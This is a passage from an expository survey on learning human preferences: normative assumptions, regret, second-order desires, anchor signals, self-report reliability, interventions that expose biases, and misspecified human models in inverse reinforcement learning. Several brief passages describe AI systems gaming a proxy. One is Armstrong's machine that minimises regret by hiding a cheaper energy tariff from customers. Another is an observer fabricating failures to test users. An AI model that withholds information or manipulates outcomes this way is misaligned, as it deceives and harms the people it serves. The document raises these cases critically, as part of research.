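Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not a shortfall in return. In *Normative assumptions*, an essay from 2017, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and then says whether she is happy with the gift. He treats her words as mere actions, which she might like or dislike performing for their own sake. Her reward function has four weights:

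- α, for getting the sword rather than the phone
- β, for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy"
- γ, an extra weight on saying "happy" after getting the sword
- δ, an extra weight on saying "happy" after getting the phone

Suppose she says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. If she is perfectly rational, β + γ must be at least 0 and β + δ at most 0. If she is anti-rational, meaning she always takes the action her reward function ranks lowest, both inequalities are reversed. Neither inequality involves α, because chance picks the gift, so her words alone don't show which gift she prefers. Assuming that expressed regret is accurate adds the missing condition, α ≥ 0.

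Armstrong then lets her influence which gift she gets. Suppose she pulls a lever that makes the sword more likely. All four pairs in the table fit what she said.

| Planner and reward | What her words were | Fits "regret is accurate"? | Fits pulling the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the sword | An honest report | Yes | Yes |
| Rational, wants the phone | A successful lie | No | No |
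| Anti-rational, wants the sword | A failed attempt to lie | Yes | No |
| Anti-rational, wants the phone | A failed attempt to be honest | No | Yes |

The lever alone can't distinguish the first pair from its sign-reversed version, the same problem as with the pedestrian who looks both ways. The assumption about regret alone doesn't rule out an anti-rational woman who wants the sword and tries to lie about it but fails. Only the first pair is consistent with both the lever and the assumption about regret.

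More complicated planners still fit the evidence. For instance, she might be competent with levers but hopeless at lying. Such a planner needs separate rules for speech and for levers, so a preference for simple explanations now gives some reason to reject it, especially if she behaves consistently in many variants of the experiment. A planner that ignores the reward also fits, but it does no harm here because the assumption pairs it with a reward function that favours the sword.

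The same assumption helps with the cake. The woman's choices showed only that d + t = 2.20, where d is her real preference for cake over fruit and t is the strength of the temptation. If she regrets eating the cake and her regret is accurate, she really prefers fruit, so d is negative and t is more than 2.20. Her regret doesn't show how strongly she prefers fruit.

It is hard to know when regret is accurate. Armstrong points out that it matters whether the person is speaking privately or to the beloved relative who just gave them the present, and whether they are really talking about that gift. If the rule needs a long list of exceptions, the machine must again separate complicated biases from real values, and simplicity no longer helps much. A reader of the essay imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice. If the cake-buyer regrets cake whenever she takes cake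 and fruit whenever she takes fruit, the assumption implies that d is both negative and positive.

Armstrong suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He also warns that a machine relying on this assumption alone might simply minimise regret, for example by never telling a customer that a cheaper energy tariff exists.

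He treats the assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants, so he thinks it should be judged by whether that definition seems good. Another reader objected that this assumes anti-realism. A realist could treat the same rule as fallible evidence that other evidence can outweigh, which seems a more natural way to handle the case of the woman who regrets everything.

### Answers, emotions and narratives

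If regret is evidence of people's values, their other statements might be too. A companion essay, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers asking people about their values. People sometimes lie, and their opinions about themselves are biased, so one might train the machine on a database of statements labelled as true or false. Armstrong replies that this is "just asking humans again", one level up. If different people do the labelling, the machine uses the biases of some to correct the biases of others.

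He looks instead at how people decide that something is a bias. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to switch. People call a change in behaviour irrational when they think its cause shouldn't matter. A theory of rationality is therefore mostly an account of which factors shouldn't affect behaviour.

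Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people hear a random number and offer more for a product if the number is high. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and Armstrong would bet that they offer more after a compliment. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The shift in behaviour could be the same size each time, yet he would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between.

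He attributes the difference to the stories people tell about themselves, in which a person has a few rich emotions, such as joy and shame, rather than thousands of tiny preferences. A random number, unlike an insult, doesn't engage any of those emotions, so people treat its effect on them as a quirk they could lose without becoming someone else. He proposes teaching a machine to recognise the main emotions and narratives before letting it interpret what people say about their values. He admits that this is still learning from human answers, but claims that people answer some kinds of question more usefully than others.

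This is plausible for anchoring but less so for the bird survey, where neither compassion for animals nor the satisfaction of having helped looks like a quirk.

### Wants about wants

The appendix to the 2018 paper offers another kind of normative assumption, that people want whatever their own decision procedures represent as desirable. Alice's poker hand illustrated this, as her call fitted both a wish for Bob's money and a wish to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could watch Alice when she knew Bob's cards. If she then folded a winning hand, most of us would conclude that she wanted him to win. But that conclusion already relies on a normative assumption, that she was not trying to win and failing.

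Armstrong based his later research programme on looking inside the decision procedure. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's own thinking that change one thing and hold everything else fixed, such as getting home before dark rather than after. The AI would collect these with short hypothetical questions, estimate the strength of each, and combine them into a single reward function.

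People also have preferences about their preferences. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these second-order desires central to his account of what a person is, using the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it. In Armstrong's scheme, a second-order preference strengthens or weakens the preferences it is about. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives the example of a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has some untidy preferences about objects on its conveyor belt, and a second-order preference that only the bins should matter. The second-order preference is stronger, so it cancels the untidy ones completely.

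Suppose the smoker's craving has a strength of 5 and their wish for good health a strength of 4. A wish not to be moved by the craving, with a strength of 2, reduces the craving to 3, so the combined reward function favours quitting. If that wish has a strength of only 0.5, the craving falls only to 4.5 and the function favours smoking. So second-order preferences don't automatically override first-order ones. This seems right, since someone brought up to be ashamed of dancing may wish they did not enjoy it, and the shame, rather than the enjoyment, could be the mistake. But the result then depends on measuring both kinds of preference on a common scale.

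The measurements rely on people's answers to questions, which are imperfect. The toy robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, and one version of the procedure gives less weight to a preference if the answers vary a lot. This deals with random variation. A reader of the essay raised the harder problem that people may make systematic errors in surveys without knowing it, for example by failing to use a consistent scale for quantities of very different sizes. The people who offered about $80 for any number of birds may have done this. The reader wanted a human model in which such errors could be inferred from evidence other than surveys, which brings back the original problem.

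People also sometimes act on second-order preferences. The cake-buyer might choose a café that sells only fruit over one that sells both fruit and cake. Someone who never felt temptation would have no reason to give up an option. Milli analyses Gul and Pesendorfer's economic model of this behaviour, in which a person first picks a menu and later picks from it under temptation. Milli's algorithm uses comparisons between menus to recover what the person wanted before facing temptation. For n items, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer.

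The algorithm works only if the person foresees the temptation, which a naive cake-buyer would not. It also treats the earlier preference as the one to learn, but Bernheim and Rangel pointed out that we can't tell from choices alone whether that is right.

### Anchoring on one trusted signal

A more modest approach is to trust one kind of behaviour and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter, with data from millions of users. People may reply to a tweet because it makes them angry, or click on it just to find out what it is. But users could also press a button marked "See less often" on notifications about tweets. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and called it the anchor. (This has nothing to do with anchoring bias.)

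Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of them. All the presses fall on the unvalued half, so the rate there is 2%. Now suppose people press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to. If replying makes no other difference to the use of the button, then

P(not valued | reply) = 0.2% / 2% = 0.1

so a reply implies a 90% chance that the person valued the notification.

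The same calculation gives wrong results for clicks. People often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it, so they might press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click. The formula would then imply that 70% of clicked notifications are unvalued, as though clicking were a sign of dislike. If they pressed the button on 3%, the formula would give 150%, which is impossible.

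Milli and colleagues ran into both problems. Their simplest model, which treated all behaviours as independent given value, produced mostly negative probabilities. A second model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button and gave a 0.32 chance of value after a click, below the starting assumption of 0.5. With the link included, the chance was 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. In this last model, a long session in the app was good evidence of value if the notification had brought the person into the app (0.91), but much weaker if they were already there (0.64).

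The researchers proved that a good anchor makes it possible to interpret all the other behaviours. For the button to be a good anchor, pressing it must carry information about value whatever else the person did, must be equally strong evidence whether or not the person clicked first, and must not influence the other behaviours. Milli later summarised the method as making a rationality assumption about just one strong signal.

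The Twitter model also required an estimate of how often people click on notifications they value and on those they don't. To get this estimate, the researchers compared notifications sent at random, none of which they assumed people valued, with notifications chosen by an algorithm, half of which they assumed people valued. These assumptions alone determine what the model infers from a click. If people click on random notifications 70% as often as on chosen ones, the model implies that 35% of clicked notifications are unvalued, regardless of how often people press the button. The researchers warn that if the algorithm has learned to attract clicks, people may click on its choices more often without valuing them more. The anchor matters more for interpreting replies and retweets.

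Choosing an anchor also takes some knowledge of why people do things. The researchers note that people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite is less clear evidence of value than it seems. They recommend user research to find such reasons. They judged their final model partly by whether its results matched their expectations, for example that a retweet is better evidence of value than a click. This is a reasonable check, but the expectations came from their own understanding of people. Like the known rewards that Shah and colleagues used, the anchor reduces what a designer has to assume about behaviour, but the remaining assumptions still have to be right.

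### From known values to unknown ones

Neither reports nor buttons cover more than a small part of what people care about. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet it is easy to predict that they don't. According to de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, such predictions are possible because people want most things for the sake of other things. The value of an outcome o is

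V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ.

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to her, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The impact of vaccination is −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 8. A machine given her attitude to flu and her beliefs about the vaccine could work this out without observing her vaccination choices.

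It could also reason backwards, inferring from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this step and may assign reward to vaccination itself. A machine with that reward function would keep booking injections after flu had disappeared. A machine can also use known values to detect mistakes. If Ben is known to hate anchovies but takes a tin of them from the shelf, he probably thought it was tuna.

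These inferences need some values to start from, which the machine has to get from behaviour or reports. They also assume that people's wants fit together rationally, which is doubtful in the cases where the human model matters most. The smoker, for example, values their health, knows what cigarettes do to it, and still smokes. The formula allows the machine either to conclude that the smoker is acting against their own values or to raise r(smoking) until the sum favours smoking.

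Still, a large network of connected values makes some bad explanations less plausible. One arbitrary r(o) may explain a single odd choice, but explaining everything Miriam does for her health this way would require assuming separate tastes for vaccines, seat belts and vegetables. This doesn't settle a case like the smoker's, where a single strong taste is believable. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it harmless. It could act on the desire they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts, and a theory of how values are connected doesn't determine which it should choose.

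### How far self-reports can be trusted

All these proposals face the same regress, because interpreting what people say about their preferences also requires a human model. Saying "I wish I could stop" is behaviour, just as lighting a cigarette is. To use the statement as evidence of what a smoker wants, the machine must assume that the smoker was sincere, knew their own mind and would have said much the same if asked another way. Defenders can reply that this model of speech is much smaller than a model of everything people do, and that researchers can test parts of it.

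Self-knowledge has been tested most directly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot, and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. They estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the typical participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Outsiders who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. Participants were much less accurate about the method they had used, such as whether they had considered only the most important attribute.

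Older studies had mostly found less self-knowledge, and Morris and colleagues argue that this was partly because those studies used the wrong human model. They assumed that everyone weighs all the features, but only 40% of participants in the new studies did. So even a test of self-reports depends on a model of how people choose, and a bad model can make honest, accurate reports look wrong.

The new studies also asked only about features that people could see and would accept as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their judgements with plausible theories, which fail when the real influence isn't obvious. Someone who pays more for chocolate because of their social security number won't mention the number. Their report is wrong about what caused the purchase, but it may still be useful for value learning, because the omission suggests that they don't care about the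 number.

Reports are more useful when they are specific. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who stated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants had rated highly on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' own text-based measures of it. Requests about length were more informative. Participants who called for brevity in written comments rewarded length less when they rated answers, even when those comments came from a previous conversation. But personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

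This favours Armstrong's use of regret, which concerns a particular action, over asking people to rank their values. Even so, a mismatch between people's stated priorities and their ratings does not show which is mistaken. Someone who says they want accuracy but rewards long answers may not know what they like, or may be overrating answers because they are long.

Research on attitudes to risk has the same problem on a larger scale. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people. About 61% of the variation between people in self-reported willingness to take risks reflected something other than random error, compared with only 25% for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. On this evidence, one answer to a question about risk is more stable than a series of choices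 in a laboratory. However, the various measures agreed poorly with one another, so a stable answer may not measure the intended attitude, and people can also be consistently wrong about themselves.

Reports are still vulnerable to framing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and later work showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. These studies are least reassuring about sincerity, because participants had little to gain by lying. A person who knows that a machine will act on their answers might have a reason to lie.

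The defenders' reply therefore holds best for private, specific and repeated statements about something the person has recently done. The smoker's wish to quit could easily meet that standard, and a machine would then have good reason to count the smoking as the mistake. Even the problem in the bird survey becomes easier. If a donor gave to the charity that sends a moving letter, an assistant could tell them how many more birds the other charity would have saved and ask whether they regret the choice. A yes would be better evidence than the survey answers, unless the assistant asked in a way that made it embarrassing to say no.

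## Changing the situation to expose the human model

An observer who doubts what people say about themselves can change their circumstances and see which human model still predicts what they do. The woman who takes cake nine times in ten may prefer cake by 2.20, as noisy rationality implies, or she may prefer fruit by 0.80 and be under a temptation of strength 3. Both models fit her choices at the old counter, so even years of watching her there could not show which is right. Suppose the café moves the cake out of sight and this removes the temptation. The temptation model now predicts a cake-to-fruit ratio of exp(−0.80), about 0.45, so she should take cake only 31% of the time. Noisy rationality still predicts 90%. Ten afternoons would usually show which prediction is wrong.

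### What many environments reveal when the model is known

Most mathematical work on observing people in several environments assumes a human model and tries to infer only the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes an agent that always acts optimally. In its example, the agent takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. Suppose the agent switches to y, four steps away, only when x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent stays at whichever square it reaches, y must be worth between 0.9⁷ and 0.9⁶ times as much as x, or 48% to 53%.

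An experimenter who could design environments freely would need few of them to learn an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's algorithm makes the agent choose between pairs of states and keeps the preferred ones until it has found the best state, then finds the worst in the same way. It then compares every other state with a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. A single environment can make one such comparison for every state at once, so for 100 states, about 20 environments would determine each reward to within 1% of the range from worst to best.

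The gambles work only if the agent judges them by their average reward. The biased person from an earlier example treats an 80% chance as 94%. If a dessert is worth 0.94 to her, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, she is indifferent between that dessert and a gamble with a stated 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst. The algorithm then records the dessert's value as 0.80, and nothing in her answers looks wrong.

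Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what a second environment adds under the causal entropy model. In a single environment, potential shaping leaves the reward open, so a policy fits every reward of the form

R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v, the person's soft value function, can be any function of the state. That leaves one free number per state. Observing the same person in a second environment gives another expression for the same reward, and the two must agree. With ten states and three actions, this makes 30 equations in 20 unknowns, the values of v in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to a constant or have no solution.

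Thirty equations in twenty unknowns rarely have a solution by chance, so a false assumption will usually leave no reward that fits the observed policies. If no reward fits, at least one assumption is false, but the failure doesn't show which one. The error could be in the human model, the assumed discount rate, or the assumption that the person wanted the same things in both environments.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple matrix calculation for checking whether the environments differ enough to recover the reward. They also proved that no number of observed people is enough if the environment includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. A person may be happier on sunny days whatever they are doing, and none of their choices would show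 it. This ambiguity is often harmless. In a simulated grid with changing wind, they could not recover the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind patterns they could compute the best behaviour under any other pattern. They acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model behind these results.

### Which changes test the human model

A new environment doesn't automatically test the human model. Suppose the café adds a surcharge that lowers the cake's reward to the woman by 1 unit. Noisy rationality predicts that the ratio of cake to fruit will fall from 9 to about 3.3. The temptation model predicts the same fall, because the temptation adds 3 to the exponent at any price. An observer could vary the price every week and both models would still fit her choices. Hiding the cake distinguishes the models because it changes the temptation itself, but someone has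 to suspect temptation before they would think to hide the cake.

Even a clear result could be explained by a change in her reward. If she takes cake only 31% of the time once it is hidden, she may enjoy it more after seeing and smelling it. Her reward for cake over fruit would then be 2.20 at the counter and −0.80 when the cake is out of sight, and she would never have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such an explanation exists whatever the experiment finds. The experiment therefore rules out noisy rationality only if we assume that seeing the cake doesn't change her reward for it.

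### How economists separate tastes, patience and beliefs

Even if people follow the softmax rule, their choices don't determine their rewards, discount rate and beliefs about the effects of their actions all at once. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions, 200 of which describe beliefs, but the person's policy supplies only ten numbers.

Assuming rational expectations removes the 200 unknowns about beliefs, since the economist can estimate the true transition probabilities from data. Economists often also assume a discount rate. They then need to assume the reward of one "anchor action" in each state, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. This leaves ten unknown rewards and ten observed numbers, so the model fits perfectly and no data are left to test it. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model fits just as well, but its predictions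 about a new tax or price may fail. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions are safe, because every reward function that fits the behaviour implies the same answer.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Abbring and Daljord that the discount rate can be inferred from people's choices, rather than guessed, if rewards meet certain restrictions and people have rational expectations. The usual restriction is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor changes a person's future without changing what they enjoy today. Suppose a small immediate payment for taking fruit raises the woman's log odds of taking it by 1, and a promise of the same payment tomorrow raises them by 0.9. If the promise doesn't affect how much she enjoys the fruit, her γ is 0.9 per day.

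A promise to pay in 30 days would also test whether she discounts at a constant rate or hyperbolically. At a constant rate, the promise should raise the log odds by 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, but for a hyperbolic discounter with the same response to a one-day delay, the rise would be 0.23. The form of discounting also affects which rewards can be distinguished from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two rewards can produce identical behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under another.

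The 0.9 could also mean that the woman is perfectly patient but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the café will forget to pay her. Her choices reveal only the product of her patience and her trust. To separate them, an economist can ask her how likely she thinks the payment is, as Charles Manski recommended in a 2004 article on measuring expectations. The economist must again decide how far to believe her, but a question about whether a payment will arrive is easier to answer honestly than one about what she values.

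These methods separate the parts of a person's decision within an assumed choice rule, usually the softmax formula. They don't test the rule.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

*From Observation to Intervention*, by Lucas Biechy and colleagues, studies when an AI system can tell that a user is biased, first by watching and then by interfering. The user faces a multi-armed bandit problem: they repeatedly choose among options, such as restaurants, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success, such as a good meal. After every meal, the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. To choose the next restaurant, they randomly draw a success rate for each one from their current beliefs and go to the one with the highest draw. This rule is called Thompson sampling. The AI sees which restaurants the user picks, but not how the meals turned out or what the user thought of them.

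A user with a static bias misjudges meals at fixed rates. A good meal registers as good with probability u, and a bad one registers as good with probability v. If a restaurant's true rate of good meals is μ, the rate the user experiences is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

One of the simulations used u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, which gives these rates for four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate μ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
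| Rate the biased user experiences, ν | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

For C, the calculation is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51. Biechy and colleagues proved that an unbiased user in a town where the true rates are those in the bottom row is exactly as likely as the biased user to make any given sequence of choices. The proof proceeds one meal at a time. If the two users start with the same beliefs and have registered the same meals so far, their beliefs still match, so they are equally likely to pick each restaurant. The next meal then registers as good with probability ν for both of them. Any history is therefore equally likely for both users, whatever its length. In the simulations, three methods of classifying users, including the theoretically optimal one, were right 50% of the time on records of up to 800 choices.

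In the table, the bias shrinks the differences between restaurants but keeps their order, so an assistant that assumed the user was unbiased would still recommend C. The researchers also tested u = 0.30 and v = 0.80. With these values, ν = 0.8 − 0.5μ, so the worst restaurant seems the best, and the assistant would learn to send the user there. An assistant with its own information about the food could avoid this mistake. In the simulations, an observer who could see the actual outcomes learned to tell the two users apart.

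### A run of forced failures

The paper's other bias is confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence. Good outcomes always register. A bad outcome registers with a probability of at most

C(1 − m)ᵖ

where m is the user's current estimate of the option's success rate and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who rates a restaurant at 0.5 notices at most a quarter of its bad meals, and one who rates it at 0.9 notices at most one in a hundred. Such a user can get stuck. Biechy and colleagues proved that, for suitable starting beliefs, there is a positive probability that the user picks an inferior option forever. In a simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones compared with always picking the best option.

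The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. The observer makes one option fail many times in a row and watches whether the user gives up on it. The model represents a user's beliefs about an option as counts of successes A and failures B, so the user's estimate of its success rate is A/(A + B). Suppose the counts start at 5 and 1, giving an estimate of 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has counts of 5 and 17, an estimate of 0.23, and good reason to try another option. A user who registered every failure as a success has counts of 21 and 1, an estimate of 0.95, and keeps choosing the same option.

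To prove that the test works, the researchers had to show that the biased user is unlikely to notice any of the failures. The chance of noticing at least one is no greater than

C Bᵖ [1/(A + B)ᵖ + 1/(A + B + 1)ᵖ + 1/(A + B + 2)ᵖ + …]

Each unnoticed failure raises the user's confidence and makes the next one harder to notice, so the terms shrink. Because p is greater than 1, their sum is finite. If the sum is small enough, the observer can identify the type of user from a long enough run of failures, within the error the observer allows.

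This test was simulated alongside a gentler one, in which the observer never dictates the user's choice. Both simulations started from counts of 5 and 1 and ran until the observer could classify 95% of users correctly.

| Version of the test | Rounds needed | Failures an unbiased user suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Observer dictates the choice and makes it fail | 16 | 16.1 |
| Observer makes the option fail only when the user picks it | 27 | 9.6 |

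The test succeeded much sooner than the 260 rounds guaranteed by the proof. But the simulated users were extremely biased. With C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user whose estimate is 0.83 notices one failure in 3,600. Both versions still worked at C = 3, when the user starts by noticing one failure in 12. At C = 4, the user starts by noticing one in nine, which is still a severe bias. The version that dictates choices took 24 rounds to identify this user, but the gentler version, which people might tolerate, had not succeeded after 600.

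Forced failures also can't distinguish a user whose static bias has v = 0 from an unbiased user in the other town, however many the observer arranges. The biased user overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good, so both users register every forced failure as a failure. Forced successes look more promising, since the unbiased user would register all of them and the biased user only a fraction u. As with the hidden cake, the observer needs to suspect what the bias is before choosing a test.

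The proof that watching fails concerns static bias, while the proof that intervening works concerns confirmation bias, so the two results don't compare watching and intervening on the same bias. Biechy and colleagues say that nobody knows whether watching alone could identify confirmation bias.

They also tried the test with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in the observer's place. From choices alone, it correctly classified users as biased or unbiased 49 to 51% of the time. With the record of forced failures added, its accuracy reached 68% if the observer had dictated choices and 55% if not. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. At best, it gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time, so much of the problem was its threshold for calling a user biased.

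In another experiment, the language model played the user. After an option failed, the model sometimes reported a success, and it did so more often when the option had a better earlier record. The rate reached 35% at a confidence of 0.83. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, but the effect was much weaker than in the main test, where simulated users with the same confidence missed nearly every failure. The paper includes no experiments on people.

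The observer chooses between two models fixed in advance. In both, the user wants good meals, starts with the same beliefs and chooses by the same rule. The models differ only in how the user perceives the food. The test classifies anyone who stays with a restaurant after a run of bad meals as biased, but a person might also stay out of habit or to support a friend who owns it. In the friend's case, the observer would mistake a goal for an error, because the goal in both models is good food. Biechy and colleagues list habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals among the explanations their models leave out.

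### Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

An intervention can refute a model only if the model makes a definite prediction about the new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a model may not make one, even under generous assumptions. The paper assumes that an AI agent makes the best choices according to its own beliefs and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment it knows, and that the observer can see the reward.

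In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of its patients have healthy blood pressure. Among those patients, the first treatment works half the time and the second always works. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The AI could favour either treatment for these people, even though the second worked better among patients with healthy blood pressure, and either preference would be consistent with its past behaviour. The other 60% of patients never had healthy blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond to the treatments if they did. The AI might therefore believe that the first treatment would work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of people on the new drug, and the second for anywhere from 40% to 100%.

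Watching the agent in more environments narrows these ranges. Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how. They also note that no prediction is possible if the agent is pursuing a reward other than the observed one and nothing is known about how the two are related. An observer of people doesn't know what reward they are pursuing.

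When a prediction fails after an intervention, the observer may have been wrong about what the person wants, how they plan, or what they thought the change meant. In the café, a woman who no longer sees any cake may conclude that it has sold out. She would then take fruit, as the temptation model predicts, without having been tempted. To rule this out, the café would have to tell her that cake was still available, but the reminder itself might tempt her.

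### What experiments cost people, and how they change them

Hiding a cake causes little inconvenience, but some interventions are worse. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, since people would get frustrated or leave. Even in the gentler version, an unbiased user suffers about ten failures and gains nothing from the test. The researchers say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that tests on people need consent, low stakes and genuine evidence against the user's belief. These conditions are hard to combine with the test they analysed, because a user who knows which failures the observer staged has no reason to learn from them. An unbiased user might then sensibly stay, as a biased user would.

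One way to reduce the burden is to choose each experiment carefully. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects a sequence of environments for a human to act in, and points out that human demonstrations cost much more than an artificial agent's. Another way is to wait for circumstances to change on their own. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person in an environment that varies over time, as the economy does. This requires no extra effort from the person, but an event such as a recession changes much more than prices. Biechy and colleagues suggest pooling data from many users who share an environment, which might reveal the true success rates and leave only a few ambiguous people to test.

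The multi-environment theorems also assume that the reward stays the same, and an intervention may change it. If the café hides its cake for a month, the woman may lose the habit of wanting it, or discover that she likes fruit more than she thought. Putting the cake back helps to check whether her tastes have changed. If she again takes it nine times in ten, they probably haven't. If she keeps choosing fruit, the month may have changed her tastes or only weakened the temptation.

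*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that vary over time, which can be ambiguous at every step, not just once. One of its remedies is to assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible, and it gives an efficient algorithm that finds an explanation with the fewest changes. This rules out erratic explanations, but it would do little to help the café, because a taste that changed when the cake disappeared requires only one change.

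If the woman really has come to prefer fruit because the café hid the cake, the observer can measure her new preference accurately but can no longer find out whether she preferred fruit all along.

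## How much a wrong human model costs

Even after experiments and interviews, a human model will be only roughly right. A slightly wrong model might lead to a slightly wrong reward function, in which case improving the model would steadily improve the result, or it might lead to a useless one. The two main mathematical analyses reach opposing conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that inferred rewards generally improve as the human model improves. Skalse and Abate conclude that very small errors in the model can ruin the inferred reward. Both groups have proofs, so their disagreement must come from what they assume and what they count as an error.

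### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights on speed and safety. The person acts according to a true model π∗ with reward θ∗. The observer assumes a different model π̃ and picks the θ̃ that makes the observed behaviour most likely. To measure how wrong π̃ is, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average drop in the log-probability of the person's actions when the assumed model replaces the true one. Their main theorem is

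average of ‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π∗ ‖ π̃), with both models given θ∗

The average on the left is over the records of behaviour the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under either model, the log-probability of any action, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

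The cake example meets this condition if we limit the possible preferences. Suppose the difference in reward between cake and fruit lies between −3 and 3, and the woman's true value is −0.80. A temptation of 0.1 raises her share of cake from 31.0% to 33.2%. The divergence is then 0.0011 and c is 0.041, so the theorem gives a useful limit of 0.23 on the typical error. The actual error is 0.1, because the observer leaves out the temptation and so counts it as taste. With the original temptation of 3, the divergence is 0.77 and c falls to 0.0025. The theorem then limits the squared error to about 620, which is uninformative because the squared error can't exceed 36 in this range.

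The observer can't calculate this limit, because the divergence compares the two models at the true reward, which the observer doesn't know. At the inferred reward of +2.20, noisy rationality predicts the tempted woman's choices perfectly. So a model can predict very well without being nearly right in the sense the theorem requires, which is the circularity objection again.

Log-concavity seems natural in simple cases. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But they also give a small navigation problem that violates log-concavity. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. If an observer sees the person go up, θ could be in either range, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

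They also work out how far particular biases can push the two models apart. If the person discounts at γ∗ and the observer assumes γ̃, then

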